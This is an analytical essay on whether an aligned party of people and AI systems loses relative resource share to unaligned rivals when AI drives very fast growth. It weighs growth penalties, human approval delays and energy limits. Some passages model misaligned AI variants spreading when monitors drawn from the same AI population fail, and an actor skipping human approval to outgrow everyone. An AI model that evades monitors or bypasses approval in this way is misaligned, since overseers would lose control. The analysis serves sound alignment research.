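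Better design could shorten this greatly, because most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only a year or so. Binder sketched a system made of thin plastic film covered with perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very well, with iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power line. It would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. After including the energy and time needed to build the factories, he estimated that the system could double every 16 days at best. Across several designs and delivery times, the shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

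So the monthly doubling in the first table is close to the physical limit for a solar-powered economy that must store power and move it over long distances. A 10% penalty would then halve relative share in between a hundred days and ten months. However, nobody has deployed these panels at scale. Binder also thinks that chips, robots and vehicles, with their long supply chains, may be harder to copy quickly than the power supply. For tiny machines that use energy where they collect it, he could not rule out doublings every few days, which is consistent with Davidson and Hadshar's last stage.

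### Whether people could agree to grow more slowly

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, doubts that a policy of accepting slower growth for the sake of safety would last. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) If one US state banned the robots, investors would build next door. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, because a two-year head start means four times the production when output doubles every year. If both gave it up, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing it.

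The same holds for savers. In the earlier example of two countries, Binder noted that rivals soon overtake "less aggressive investors" when returns on capital are high. An aligned party with a growth penalty is by definition a less aggressive investor.

The same pressure affects the aligned party's own decisions. Competitors will overtake a company that uses a tenth of its machines to check the others, and its quickest remedy is to check less. That would reduce the growth penalty by giving up some of the alignment that the checking provided. If the company's leaders expect to be overtaken, they may check less before any rival has gained on them.

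But Binder is arguing about stopping growth altogether, and keeping relative share steady is much easier. Relative share falls only when rivals grow at different rates. If a government made every company in the country assign a tenth of its machines to checking, they would all grow at 90% of full speed and none would lose ground to another. The penalty would matter only against people outside the law's reach. If those outsiders started with 1% of the world's resources, they would need about 66 doublings to draw level, so at one doubling a year an agreement covering the other 99% could hold for decades. The hard part is covering nearly everyone early on.

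In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) studied a version of this problem in which AI systems compete with one another. In biology, *mutualism* is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni argues that mutual need between humans and AI, which some people hope will keep them on good terms, cannot replace alignment.

In the model, humans and an AI bargain over one unit of resources. An AI that does not care about humans gives them something only because they contribute to its production or because they could harm it if bargaining failed. Mohseni assumes that both reasons weaken as the AI becomes more capable. Once they are gone, humans stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI cares about them.

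Mohseni then asks whether AIs that care would survive competition. Mohseni's theorem assumes that variants of an AI grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves humans a share h and keeps 1 − h. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors detect it with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants spread if and only if σq is less than h.

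Suppose aligned variants leave humans 10% (h), and monitors take half (σ) of what a misaligned variant has when they catch one. The monitors must then catch at least a fifth of misaligned variants to keep them from spreading. If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread among them. This creates a tipping point when the misaligned share of the population reaches 1 − h/(σq₀), where q₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is aligned. If q₀ is 40%, the tipping point is one-half, and misaligned variants die out below that share and take over above it. Mohseni advises recruiting monitors from outside the population they watch.

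If "grow in proportion" means that growth rates are proportional to the resources kept, the theorem can be rewritten as a growth penalty:

τ = (h − σq)/(1 − σq)

With h at 10%, the penalty is 10% without monitoring, about 5% when misaligned variants lose 5% of their resources on average, and zero when they lose 10%. Monitors can therefore remove the penalty without eliminating the unaligned party, by making misalignment reduce resources as much as alignment does. This relaxes the simple model's assumption that nobody takes anything from anyone else, since monitoring can remove the penalty only if somebody has the power to confiscate resources.

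The result depends heavily on the growth assumption, which Mohseni states openly but does not derive. The assumption probably fails while people still choose which models to copy, because an AI's spread then depends on what customers and developers want from it. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a model as a sanction, so a developer who retires every misaligned model it finds is imposing a very large one.

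The theorem also compares AI variants with each other and leaves out what humans do with their share. The aligned party consists of people and their AIs together. The 10% that people receive creates a growth penalty for the party only to the extent that they consume it instead of investing it in factories that grow as fast as anyone else's.

Growth also reduces the share of the economy needed to support people, as Mohseni accepts. If the economy became a thousand times larger, an aligned AI could leave people 1% of it and they would still have ten times as much as the whole world has now. With h at 1%, relative share halves only after 100 doublings. This may reassure anyone who mainly wants people to be rich. It is less reassuring for Christiano, who cares about the ratio between the parties' resources, because people would directly control only 1% of the economy and depend on the AI's goodwill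 for the rest.

### Why many economists expect much slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to annual growth at best. The best-known example is Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which circulated in 2024 and was published in a journal in 2025. Acemoglu estimates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For instance, saving 14% on 5% of tasks makes the economy about 0.7% more productive. He estimates a gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years, which would leave the economy's doubling time almost unchanged and the 250-year figure intact.

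Binder objects that this assumes AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level for a decade. In the first part of his series, he argues more generally that a fully automated economy could physically double about once a year, so a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen. That forecast may well be correct, but he regards it as a claim about technology, on which economists have no special authority.

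*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) allows a partial test of this reply. It reports a survey of 69 leading economists, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. In one scenario for 2030, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do all the work in autonomous factories. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Their median growth forecast was 2.5% a year, and still only 3.5% when they assumed the scenario would happen. Their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

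At 3.5% annual growth an economy doubles in 20 years, so a 10% penalty would take 200 years to halve relative share. At 7% it would take about a century. These economists had accepted nearly full automation for the sake of argument and still forecast growth many times slower than Binder's, so his reply fits them less well than it fits Acemoglu.

It may still fit better than it seems. In the same scenario, the economists expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6% in 2025, so many respondents probably pictured an economy far less automated than the one Binder modelled, in which machines do everything. The economists also forecast GDP, which values goods at market prices, while Binder counts physical output. When machines make nearly everything, factory goods become extremely cheap, so a huge rise in their quantity may add little to GDP. Physical output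 is the better measure of resources for a party that wants to build more factories.

The economists were cautious because electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and because power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Some also mentioned war or social collapse. Binder's model already includes construction times, which lengthen the doubling time by a couple of months in the emergency case. He thinks slow adoption would delay the explosion without preventing it. War could prevent it, but input-output tables don't account for war.

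Economists also worry about work that machines cannot do. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This supports the urgency argument less than it might appear to, because a twentyfold expansion is only 4.3 doublings. If growth stopped there, a 10% penalty would reduce the aligned party's relative share by about a quarter and no further.

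Chips may be a more immediate bottleneck. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States argues that even if humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, chip output would grow by 8.4% to 9.1% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 7%. For the most advanced chips, growth would rise from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%. At 9% a year, output doubles in about eight years. Binder's fastest-growing economy devotes only about half a percent of its output to data centres, so it could afford to spend far more on chips than his model assumes. But more money may not shorten the years it takes to build and tune a chip factory. The engineer's forecast also covers only the next two or three years, when Binder too expects slow progress.

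Scenarios with less automation fall between the two camps. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030 in three scenarios. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows at 15% a year, doubling every five years. At that rate, a 10% penalty would halve relative share in 50 years. That is slow enough for research to reduce the penalty, though someone starting a career today would live to see much of the loss.

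### When it might start

All of this depends on when AGI arrives. Binder wrote in August 2026: "No one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050." The 14% chance the economists gave the fastest scenario by 2030 may already be out of date. Their survey closed in February, and by August Binder was reporting that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Narayanan (2026) argued in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, automation will spread task by task, and the economy will speed up over many years instead of switching to annual doublings.

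Binder estimates that, at a 10% penalty, the aligned party's relative share would first halve 16 to 24 years after full automation. That would be between 2046 and 2054 if automation is complete in 2030, or between 2066 and 2074 if it is complete in 2050. At today's pace of growth, the aligned party would lose only about 5% of its relative share during the twenty-year delay.

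## The view that some costs still run on the calendar

The halving rule assumes that alignment reduces the growth rate by a constant fraction, as when a company uses a tenth of its machines to check the others. The rule does not fit a company whose managers must approve every new factory, because reading the plans might take a manager a week whether the factory takes two years to build or a month. On this view, the arithmetic of doublings is sound, but it leaves out some of the penalties an aligned party would face and most of the ways people could respond to them.

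### Three kinds of penalty

The earlier derivation covered a *proportional penalty*, which costs the same relative share per doubling however many years the doubling takes.

A *fixed gap* takes the same number of percentage points off the aligned party's growth every year. Imagine a charity that gives away 1% of its assets each year, while a rival fund with the same investments gives away nothing. If the investments grow at rate g, the charity's wealth grows at g − 0.01, whatever g happens to be. As noted earlier, a gap of c lowers the logarithm of relative share by c each year, so after T years

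R(end) = R(start) × e^(−cT)

If the charity grows more slowly than its rival by a fixed number of percentage points, its loss of relative share depends on how many years pass, whatever the growth rate or the number of doublings. With a gap of one percentage point, relative share halves every 69 years in a slump or a boom. If the rival doubles every 23 years, which is growth of about 3% a year, ten doublings take 230 years and the charity loses 90% of its relative share. If the rival doubles every year, the charity loses less than 10% over ten doublings. Faster growth is therefore no reason to act sooner when the gap is fixed.

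A *fixed delay* adds the same length of time to every production cycle. Let D be the time the unaligned party takes to double and L the delay that the aligned party adds to each doubling. The aligned party then doubles every D + L, so its growth rate is D/(D + L) of its rival's, and the growth penalty is

τ = L/(D + L)

Over T years, the unaligned party doubles T/D times and the aligned party doubles T/(D + L) times. The aligned party's relative share therefore changes by a factor of 2^(−TL/(D(D + L))), which depends on both the number of years and the doubling time.

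The table below converts one example of each kind into a growth penalty.

| Doubling time of the unaligned party | A tenth of the growth rate | One percentage point a year | One week added to each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 10% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 years | 10% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 month | 10% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 1 week | 10% | 0.03% | 50% |

### What one week of approval costs

Suppose people take a week to approve each doubling of the aligned party's factories. At a 23-year doubling time, relative share would halve after about 1,200 doublings, or nearly 28,000 years, and no economy will double 1,200 times. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, it halves after 64 doublings, or 76 years. At a doubling time of one month, it halves in a little over five months, and at one week, in two weeks. The safeguard is the same in every case, so a rule that seemed to have no effect on the aligned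 party's share when legislators adopted it could become its largest source of lost share.

This could happen late and quickly. In the accelerating history from earlier, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If approval adds a week to each doubling, the aligned party still has 85% of its starting relative share after eight doublings, nearly 40 years in. The last two doublings take six weeks and reduce that to 59%.

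The formula is pessimistic in assuming that all the aligned party's growth stops during the week. If existing machines keep working and only new ones wait for approval, Binder's equation for construction delays applies, with the approval time as the delay. The penalty is then 13% instead of 19% at one doubling a month, and 36% instead of 50% at one a week.

The realistic speed of growth also matters. Binder's range for existing technology is one doubling every four to eight months, and at that pace a one-week wait for approval reduces resource share by 3% to 5%. Many approvals take longer. A six-month wait for a permit reduces resource share by 2% if the rival doubles every 23 years and by 43% if the rival doubles every eight months.

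Binder's fastest case in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* removes all regulatory and administrative time, including such permits, and keeps only delays that physics imposes. Concrete and furnace linings have to cure, chip factories need time to raise the proportion of chips that work, and living things need time to grow. Unlike permits, which slow only the party that waits for them, these delays slow both parties, so they don't change relative share. They even reduce the effect of approval delays, because they keep the rival's doubling time from shrinking further.

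### Doublings in a legislative term

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would have taken three months from launch to Hiroshima, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks."

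MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen faster. That is also why the years dropped out of the earlier derivation. Problems arise when technology speeds up but people don't. They compare this to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They expect automated industry to double its output every few years or even months, and think the doubling time could fall to days or weeks at the peak. Political terms last years, and many treaties take years to negotiate. A member of the US House of Representatives serves for two years. If the economy doubles every 23 years, it completes less than a tenth of a doubling in that term and grows by 6%. If it doubles every 1.2 years, it completes 1.7 doublings and more than triples. At one month per doubling, it completes 24 and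 grows by a factor of 17 million. At one week it would complete 104, though growth would surely run into physical limits long before that.

Other responses take different amounts of time. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, gives 0.1 to 0.5 years for changes in interest rates, one to three years for new transfer payments, and three to ten years for labour-market reforms such as retraining.

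| Response | Doublings at 23 years each | Doublings at 1.2 years each | Doublings at 1 month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 0.004–0.02 | 0.1–0.4 | 1–6 |
| New transfer payments | 0.04–0.13 | 0.8–2.5 | 12–36 |
| One two-year term | 0.09 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Labour-market reform | 0.13–0.43 | 2.5–8.3 | 36–120 |

If legislators notice a 10% growth penalty on their first day in office and remove it on their last, the aligned party loses 0.6% of its relative share by then at the slowest of these speeds, 11% at the middle one and 81% at the fastest.

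Governments are unlikely to notice a change on the first day. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, separates the time governments take to see a change from the time they take to act on it. No widely adopted public framework yet tracks how many such machines are in use, so seeing the change might take as long as acting on it. AI also keeps changing while governments respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts AI capabilities that improve from month to month with major laws that take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

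Each change may also cost more when it happens faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites economists who think that the "China shock", the sudden rise in Chinese imports that cost many American factory workers their jobs, did more damage because it came so fast. If the aligned party compensates displaced workers and its rival does not, a cost that rises with speed adds to the aligned party's growth penalty, as a fixed delay does.

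### A nine-month lead

A lead over competitors also depends on calendar time. Davidson ends Forethought's article on whether one country could outgrow the world with the case of a single company that gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The company uses it to acquire physical capital (factories, machines and buildings) before a rival automates AI research and gathers a similar number of chips.

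Davidson generously assumes that the company has $1 trillion of capital and nine more months of monopoly. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion after nine months, more than everyone else owns together. The margin is thin, because passing $400 trillion takes 8.6 doublings. If its capital doubled every year instead, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months.

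Requiring a week of human approval per doubling would also defeat the company's plan to take over the economy, because the company would complete only 7.3 doublings in nine months and end with about $160 trillion. Here the delay protects everyone else by slowing the company, which would therefore have a strong reason to avoid the approval.

The example assumes that the rest of the world doesn't grow. If the other $400 trillion doubled at the annual pace Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would grow to about $670 trillion, and the company would fall short even with monthly doublings. Davidson doubted that monthly doublings would occur immediately after AGI and called the whole outcome plausible but unlikely. In a later edit he raised his estimate somewhat, because he now thinks the analysis should start from the more capable AI that would exist after a burst of rapid software progress. Such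 AI could find faster ways to copy physical capital.

The company has to hold off antitrust cases and government intervention only until it has finished growing, and with monthly doublings an ordinary lawsuit would last longer than that growth.

### Fifty AI generations in one human generation

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, give an extreme case of this mismatch by comparing AI generations with human ones. They treat AI systems as lineages subject to natural selection, with each generation being a cycle of training and deployment lasting three months to a year. A human generation takes 25 to 30 years, so it spans roughly 25 to 120 AI generations.

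Lo and Zhao model an aligned AI that spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, such as public health, and a self-directed AI that spends everything on copying itself. They ask what happens once people no longer control which systems get copied. If people help both types equally from then on, each generation without a major failure multiplies the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems by 1 − c. If c is 5%, 50 generations reduce the ratio to 0.95^50, or about 8% of its starting value, within one human generation. After 25 generations it would be 28%, and after 120 it would be 0.2%.

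This cost recurs with each training cycle, so whether it acts as a proportional penalty or a fixed gap depends on what sets the length and yield of a cycle. If the self-directed systems double with every cycle, a 5% cost cuts their growth rate by 7.4%, however long the cycles are. If cycles always take six months, the cost is a fixed gap of about ten percentage points a year, and faster copying within each cycle would not widen it. Lo and Zhao note that some of their results change with the definition of a generation.

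Reaching 8% also requires that people do nothing useful for 25 years. A reform that took ten years would arrive after 20 six-month cycles, when the ratio had fallen to 36%, and one that took a two-year term would arrive when the ratio was still 81%.

In the model, people can respond without regaining control. Copies of one AI system share software and infrastructure, so one fault can disable all of them at once. If people repair aligned systems first, helping people becomes a form of insurance, and selection can favour it despite the disadvantage it carries. The protection is limited. If a fault strikes in 2% of generations and alignment carries a 10% disadvantage, selection favours aligned behaviour at most a fifth of the time, and none at all once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

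Where people keep favouring aligned systems, the decline can be very slow. Lo and Zhao simulated three populations of AI systems that had become largely aligned under human control. One human generation (50 AI generations) after control ended, the average share of aligned behaviour was still at least 87% in all three, although selection was pushing it towards 20%, 38% and 48%. The median time to get within five percentage points of those levels was 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones. So a large number of AI generations doesn't by itself mean a fast loss, because the speed depends just as much on the advantage per generation.

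In another set of simulations, a larger human population is better able to repair AI systems, which makes alignment more valuable to those systems. Lo and Zhao ran these simulations 1,000 times from the same starting point, and human growth became self-sustaining within ten human generations in 52% of runs. The outcome depended on the order of accidents. In one run that ended well, AI systems suffered five major failures during the first human generation, compared with one in a run that ended badly. The five failures held back AI growth while the human population was still increasing.

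Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Some parts of the model also have people adapt more slowly than they really do. For instance, willingness to check AI systems spreads only as the people who have it raise more children, but a real government could require checks within a few years.

### Whether AI could speed up human decisions

One reply is that AI would also speed up lawyers, inspectors and legislators. If review time (L) shrank in proportion to doubling time (D), L/(D + L) would stay constant, and the delay would become a proportional penalty instead of a fixed one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of this. They suggest that AI diplomats could broker agreements between rivals, and that AI systems could verify and enforce treaties that nobody can police today.

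How much AI agents can speed up a review depends on how much of it only people can do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to work done with AI agents. Under this law, extra processors can't speed up the part of a job that has to be done in sequence, so a job that is one-tenth sequential can never run more than ten times faster. In the paper, AI agents are the processors and human judgement is the sequential part.

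If a tenth of the one-week approval requires a person, the approval still takes about 17 hours, however fast the AI is. That reduces the growth penalty from 19% to 2% at one doubling a month, and from 50% to 9% at one a week. At one doubling a day, the penalty would still be 41%. The penalty depends only on the ratio of approval time (L) to doubling time (D), so if the aligned party reviews ten times faster and its rival doubles ten times faster, the penalty stays the same. At Binder's speeds, a tenfold faster review is probably enough.

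Evidence from workplaces is less encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI increased the volume of code its programmers submitted for review. At the 2025 peak, nine-tenths of changes were finished within about 66 hours. That time fell in early 2026, but only because more changes skipped serious human review. For properly reviewed changes, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the volume increased. This is one company, and the monthly figures are noisy, but the delay for properly reviewed changes didn't shrink as output grew.

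*Queue & AI* (2026) offers an explanation based on the mathematics of queues. AI can reduce the average time people spend on a task while making everyone wait longer, because most AI drafts need only a quick look but a few contain hidden errors that take a long time to fix. In a made-up example, tasks reach a single reviewer at random, four an hour on average. If each takes ten minutes by hand, the average wait is also ten minutes. If, with AI, nine in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 50, the average time per task falls to 6.8 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 15 because everything behind a 50-minute task waits for it. When the queue is long, a sensible reviewer may check each draft less carefully, because every extra minute delays all the other tasks.

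People could instead let AI give the approval. That would remove the delay, but people introduced the approval because they did not yet trust AI systems to act unchecked. If they could thoroughly verify one AI reviewer, they would need to do so only once rather than with every doubling, though they would have to repeat the check whenever they upgraded the reviewer.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) distinguishes doubling time from *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI helps build better AI. One generation can contain several doublings. If people approved the aligned party's expansion once every four monthly doublings, the one-week penalty would fall from 19% to 5%, though its factories would multiply sixteenfold between checks.

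Ord's main result sets a limit on that approach. Growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date, as some models of AI progress predict, only if generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. Ord expects physical limits to end such growth in any case. Before then, an aligned party that keeps even a short human check in every generation could accelerate for a while, but a rival without one could keep shortening its generations after the aligned party no longer could.

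Some delays also serve a purpose. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice contributed. AI could draft the notice in seconds, but the 15 days give people time to read it and prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI advisers would help a good deal, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the speed of good decisions.

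Deciding in advance is more promising. Unemployment benefits rise in a recession without a new vote, and *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* finds that when AI spreads quickly, only such automatic measures and monetary policy act in time to prevent the initial crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing now on a signal that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Legislators could also set deadlines in doublings, for example by requiring a new safety review each time national electricity use doubles.

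The people who write such rules have to choose the right measure years in advance. Some governments based their requirements for AI developers on the computing power used to train a model. Developers then found that they could make models more capable by using more computing power when the models answer questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thresholds based on training may miss these gains.

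## How many doublings remain before physical limits

On the third view, a growth penalty reduces the aligned party's relative share by a fixed proportion with each economic doubling, and does no further harm once growth stops. Physics allows only so many doublings, so the total loss has a maximum, however fast the economy grows and whenever growth begins.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) argues that growth rates must fall to near zero soon by cosmic standards, because present trends in computing, energy use or economic output would reach impossible quantities within a few centuries or a few thousand years if they continued. The essay compares growth to blowing up a balloon, where marks that appear while it expands grow with it and later marks do not. If shares of resources behave like those marks, a loss during the growth period would be limited in size but might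 last as long as civilisation does, possibly more than a trillion years.

So the size of the maximum matters, and it depends on what one counts. Energy is a good place to start, because making anything takes energy and physicists know roughly how much there is.

### The energy limits

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules), an average of about 19 terawatts. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that demand grew by 1.3%, or 8 exajoules, in 2025, which implies a slightly higher total of about 620 exajoules, or nearly 20 terawatts. Rounding to 20 terawatts is accurate enough here, since a 5% error changes the count by only 0.07 of a doubling.

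The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) added a fourth level, for all the galaxies a civilisation starting from Earth today could ever reach, and estimated the power available at each level.

The first two figures are easy to check. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with a radius of 6,371 kilometres and an area of 1.28 × 10^14 square metres, so it receives 1.7 × 10^17 watts, which Ord rounds to 2 × 10^17. A sphere centred on the Sun and passing through Earth has a radius of 150 million kilometres and an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. The same 1,360 watts cross each square metre of this sphere, so the Sun's total output is about 4 × 10^26 watts.

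The Milky Way shines about a hundred billion times as brightly as the Sun, at 4 × 10^37 watts. The last level, all the galaxies within reach, is the least certain. Because space is expanding ever faster, even light that leaves Earth today can never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord estimates that the roughly 20 billion galaxies within that distance give off 4 × 10^46 watts. That is only a billion times the Milky Way's output, because the average galaxy is much dimmer than ours.

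*A Map of the Universe*, a paper on cosmic distances, allows a rough check of Ord's figure. It estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, and that the average star emits about a twentieth as much blue light as the Sun. If the same ratio holds for light of all colours, those stars together emit 4 × 10^46 watts. This matches Ord's figure exactly, but partly by luck, since both of the paper's numbers are approximate.

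The number of doublings to each limit is log2(limit ÷ (2 × 10^13 watts)). For the sunlight reaching Earth, the ratio is 10,000, which gives 13.3 doublings.

| Limit | Power in watts | Multiple of present use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 10^4 | 13.3 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^13 | 44.2 |
| All starlight in the Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^24 | 80.7 |
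| All starlight in the reachable galaxies | 4 × 10^46 | 2 × 10^33 | 110.6 |

Large errors in these limits have small effects on the count, since a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings. If spacecraft could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach a thousandth as much matter, and the last limit would fall by ten doublings, to about 100. Waiting a billion years to set out would put about a fifth of the galaxies out of reach, lowering the limit by a third of a doubling.

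The physicist Tom Murphy reached similar numbers by a different route. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), he assumed that energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, which is close to its past rate. It would then exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth in just over 400 years (about 13 doublings), the Sun's whole output in 1,300 years (about 43) and the combined output of every star in the Milky Way in 2,400 years (about 80). He meant this to show that such growth is absurd. Light needs 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could collect its energy on that schedule.

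A civilisation could in principle obtain more energy than starlight provides. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter that falls into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass. If people could build the equipment to capture it, this would provide at least 57 times as much energy from the same matter, or nearly six more doublings. Ord also notes that if people could extract dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the expansion of space, the supply would grow without limit. The claim that growth must stop assumes that people will never learn how to extract dark energy, though nobody knows how to now.

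### Waste heat on Earth

On Earth, heat becomes a limit first. Nearly all the energy people use, whatever its source, ends up as heat that the planet has to radiate into space.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat adds little to warming yet, but it grows in proportion to energy use.

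A planet's temperature settles where the heat it radiates equals the heat it receives. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the whole surface and over day and night. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of temperature. If people add Q watts per square metre to a planet at an average of 288 kelvin (15°C), Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming becomes

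ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

One threshold is about 6°C of rapid warming, which simulations of food webs suggest could cause a collapse of biodiversity around the world. The other is about 42°C, at which Earth would begin to lose its oceans as water vapour rose high into the atmosphere and escaped. Between them, at about 12°C, heat stress would make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals.

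Putting 6°C into the formula gives a Q of 20.5 watts per square metre, about 510 times the present level, or 9 doublings. The 12°C threshold is 10 doublings away and the 42°C threshold is 12, so three very different disasters fall within three doublings of each other.

The temperature record would provide little warning, because waste heat would have warmed Earth by only 0.4°C after five doublings of energy use. Warming would reach 3°C after eight doublings and 6°C after nine. The formula probably underestimates the warming. It predicts 0.36°C from waste heat for heavily industrialised regions in 2100, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. Correcting for this would bring each threshold forward by about half a doubling at most.

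Solar power collected on Earth causes less warming, because panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the surface would otherwise have reflected. For perfectly black panels over average terrain, the extra heat is 30% of the power they absorb. An economy running on such panels could double its energy use about 1.7 more times before reaching the same temperature, so the 6°C threshold would be nearly 11 doublings away. At that point the panels would cover a fifth of the planet. Covering all of it would warm Earth by about 27°C. Real panels turn only part of the light into electricity, so they would supply less energy by the time they reached the threshold.

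Beaming solar power down from space does not avoid the heat limit, because the energy still becomes heat on Earth. Growth past that limit requires moving industry itself off the planet. The Sun's total output is 31 doublings above the sunlight that reaches Earth, and almost all of those doublings would have to happen away from Earth.

Waste heat may also affect the two parties differently. People need a habitable Earth, but some machines could work on a much hotter one. If the aligned party stopped after 9 doublings to protect the climate and its rival went on to 13.3, the aligned party's relative share would fall by a factor of about 20 from this alone. The rival would be damaging other people's property, which the simple model rules out. In practice, people would need an enforceable limit on waste heat long before nine doublings.

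### How much more output each joule can give

The Energy Institute notes that energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years while the world economy has grown 14-fold. The economy therefore doubled 3.8 times and energy use 2.6 times. The remaining 1.2 doublings of the economy came from getting more output from each joule, partly through better machines and partly through a shift to activities that need less energy.

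According to the IEA, energy use per unit of output fell by nearly 2% in 2025, after falling about 1.3% a year between 2019 and 2024. At the 1.3% rate, output per joule doubles every 53 years.

Engineers cannot keep this up by improving machines alone. Murphy reviewed the main uses of energy in the United States in *Can Economic Growth Last?*, a 2011 post on his blog Do the Math. Heat engines, such as power stations and petrol engines, account for about two-thirds of the total. Power stations convert 30 to 40% of their heat into work, and thermodynamics caps an engine running between 1,500 kelvin and room temperature at 80%. Refrigerators and the best LED lamps were within a factor of three of their theoretical limits, and electric motors already wasted very little energy.

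Large efficiency gains in small sectors add little overall. If a tenth of all energy is used to heat homes and water, and ideal heat pumps cut this tenfold, total energy use would fall by only 9%. Murphy concluded that efficiency could still improve by about a factor of two, or one doubling, and allowed that others might say three or four, or up to two doublings.

Ember, a think tank that works with the Energy Institute, more recently estimated that two-thirds of the world's energy supply escapes as heat without doing anything useful. Eliminating all of that waste would only triple the useful energy from the same supply, which is 1.6 doublings and fits the range above. People can also reduce the useful energy they need, for instance by insulating a house, but Murphy points out that cooking a meal or pushing a ship through water will always take some.

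Computing has much more room. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, proportional to temperature. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Today's AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 operations per joule. If each operation erases 100 bits (a made-up but plausible number), the chips use about 3.5 million times the minimum, so computation per joule could double about 22 more times. Running the computers at 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of deep space, would allow another seven doublings.

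Ord describes how a civilisation could get more computation from the same energy by saving it until the expansion of space has lowered the background temperature. In 500 billion years that temperature would be about a trillionth of today's, allowing 40 more doublings. After 1.4 trillion years it would stop falling at about 10^-30 kelvin, bringing the total gain to about 100 doublings. Ord presents this only as an upper bound, since it may be impossible to build computers that work at such temperatures.

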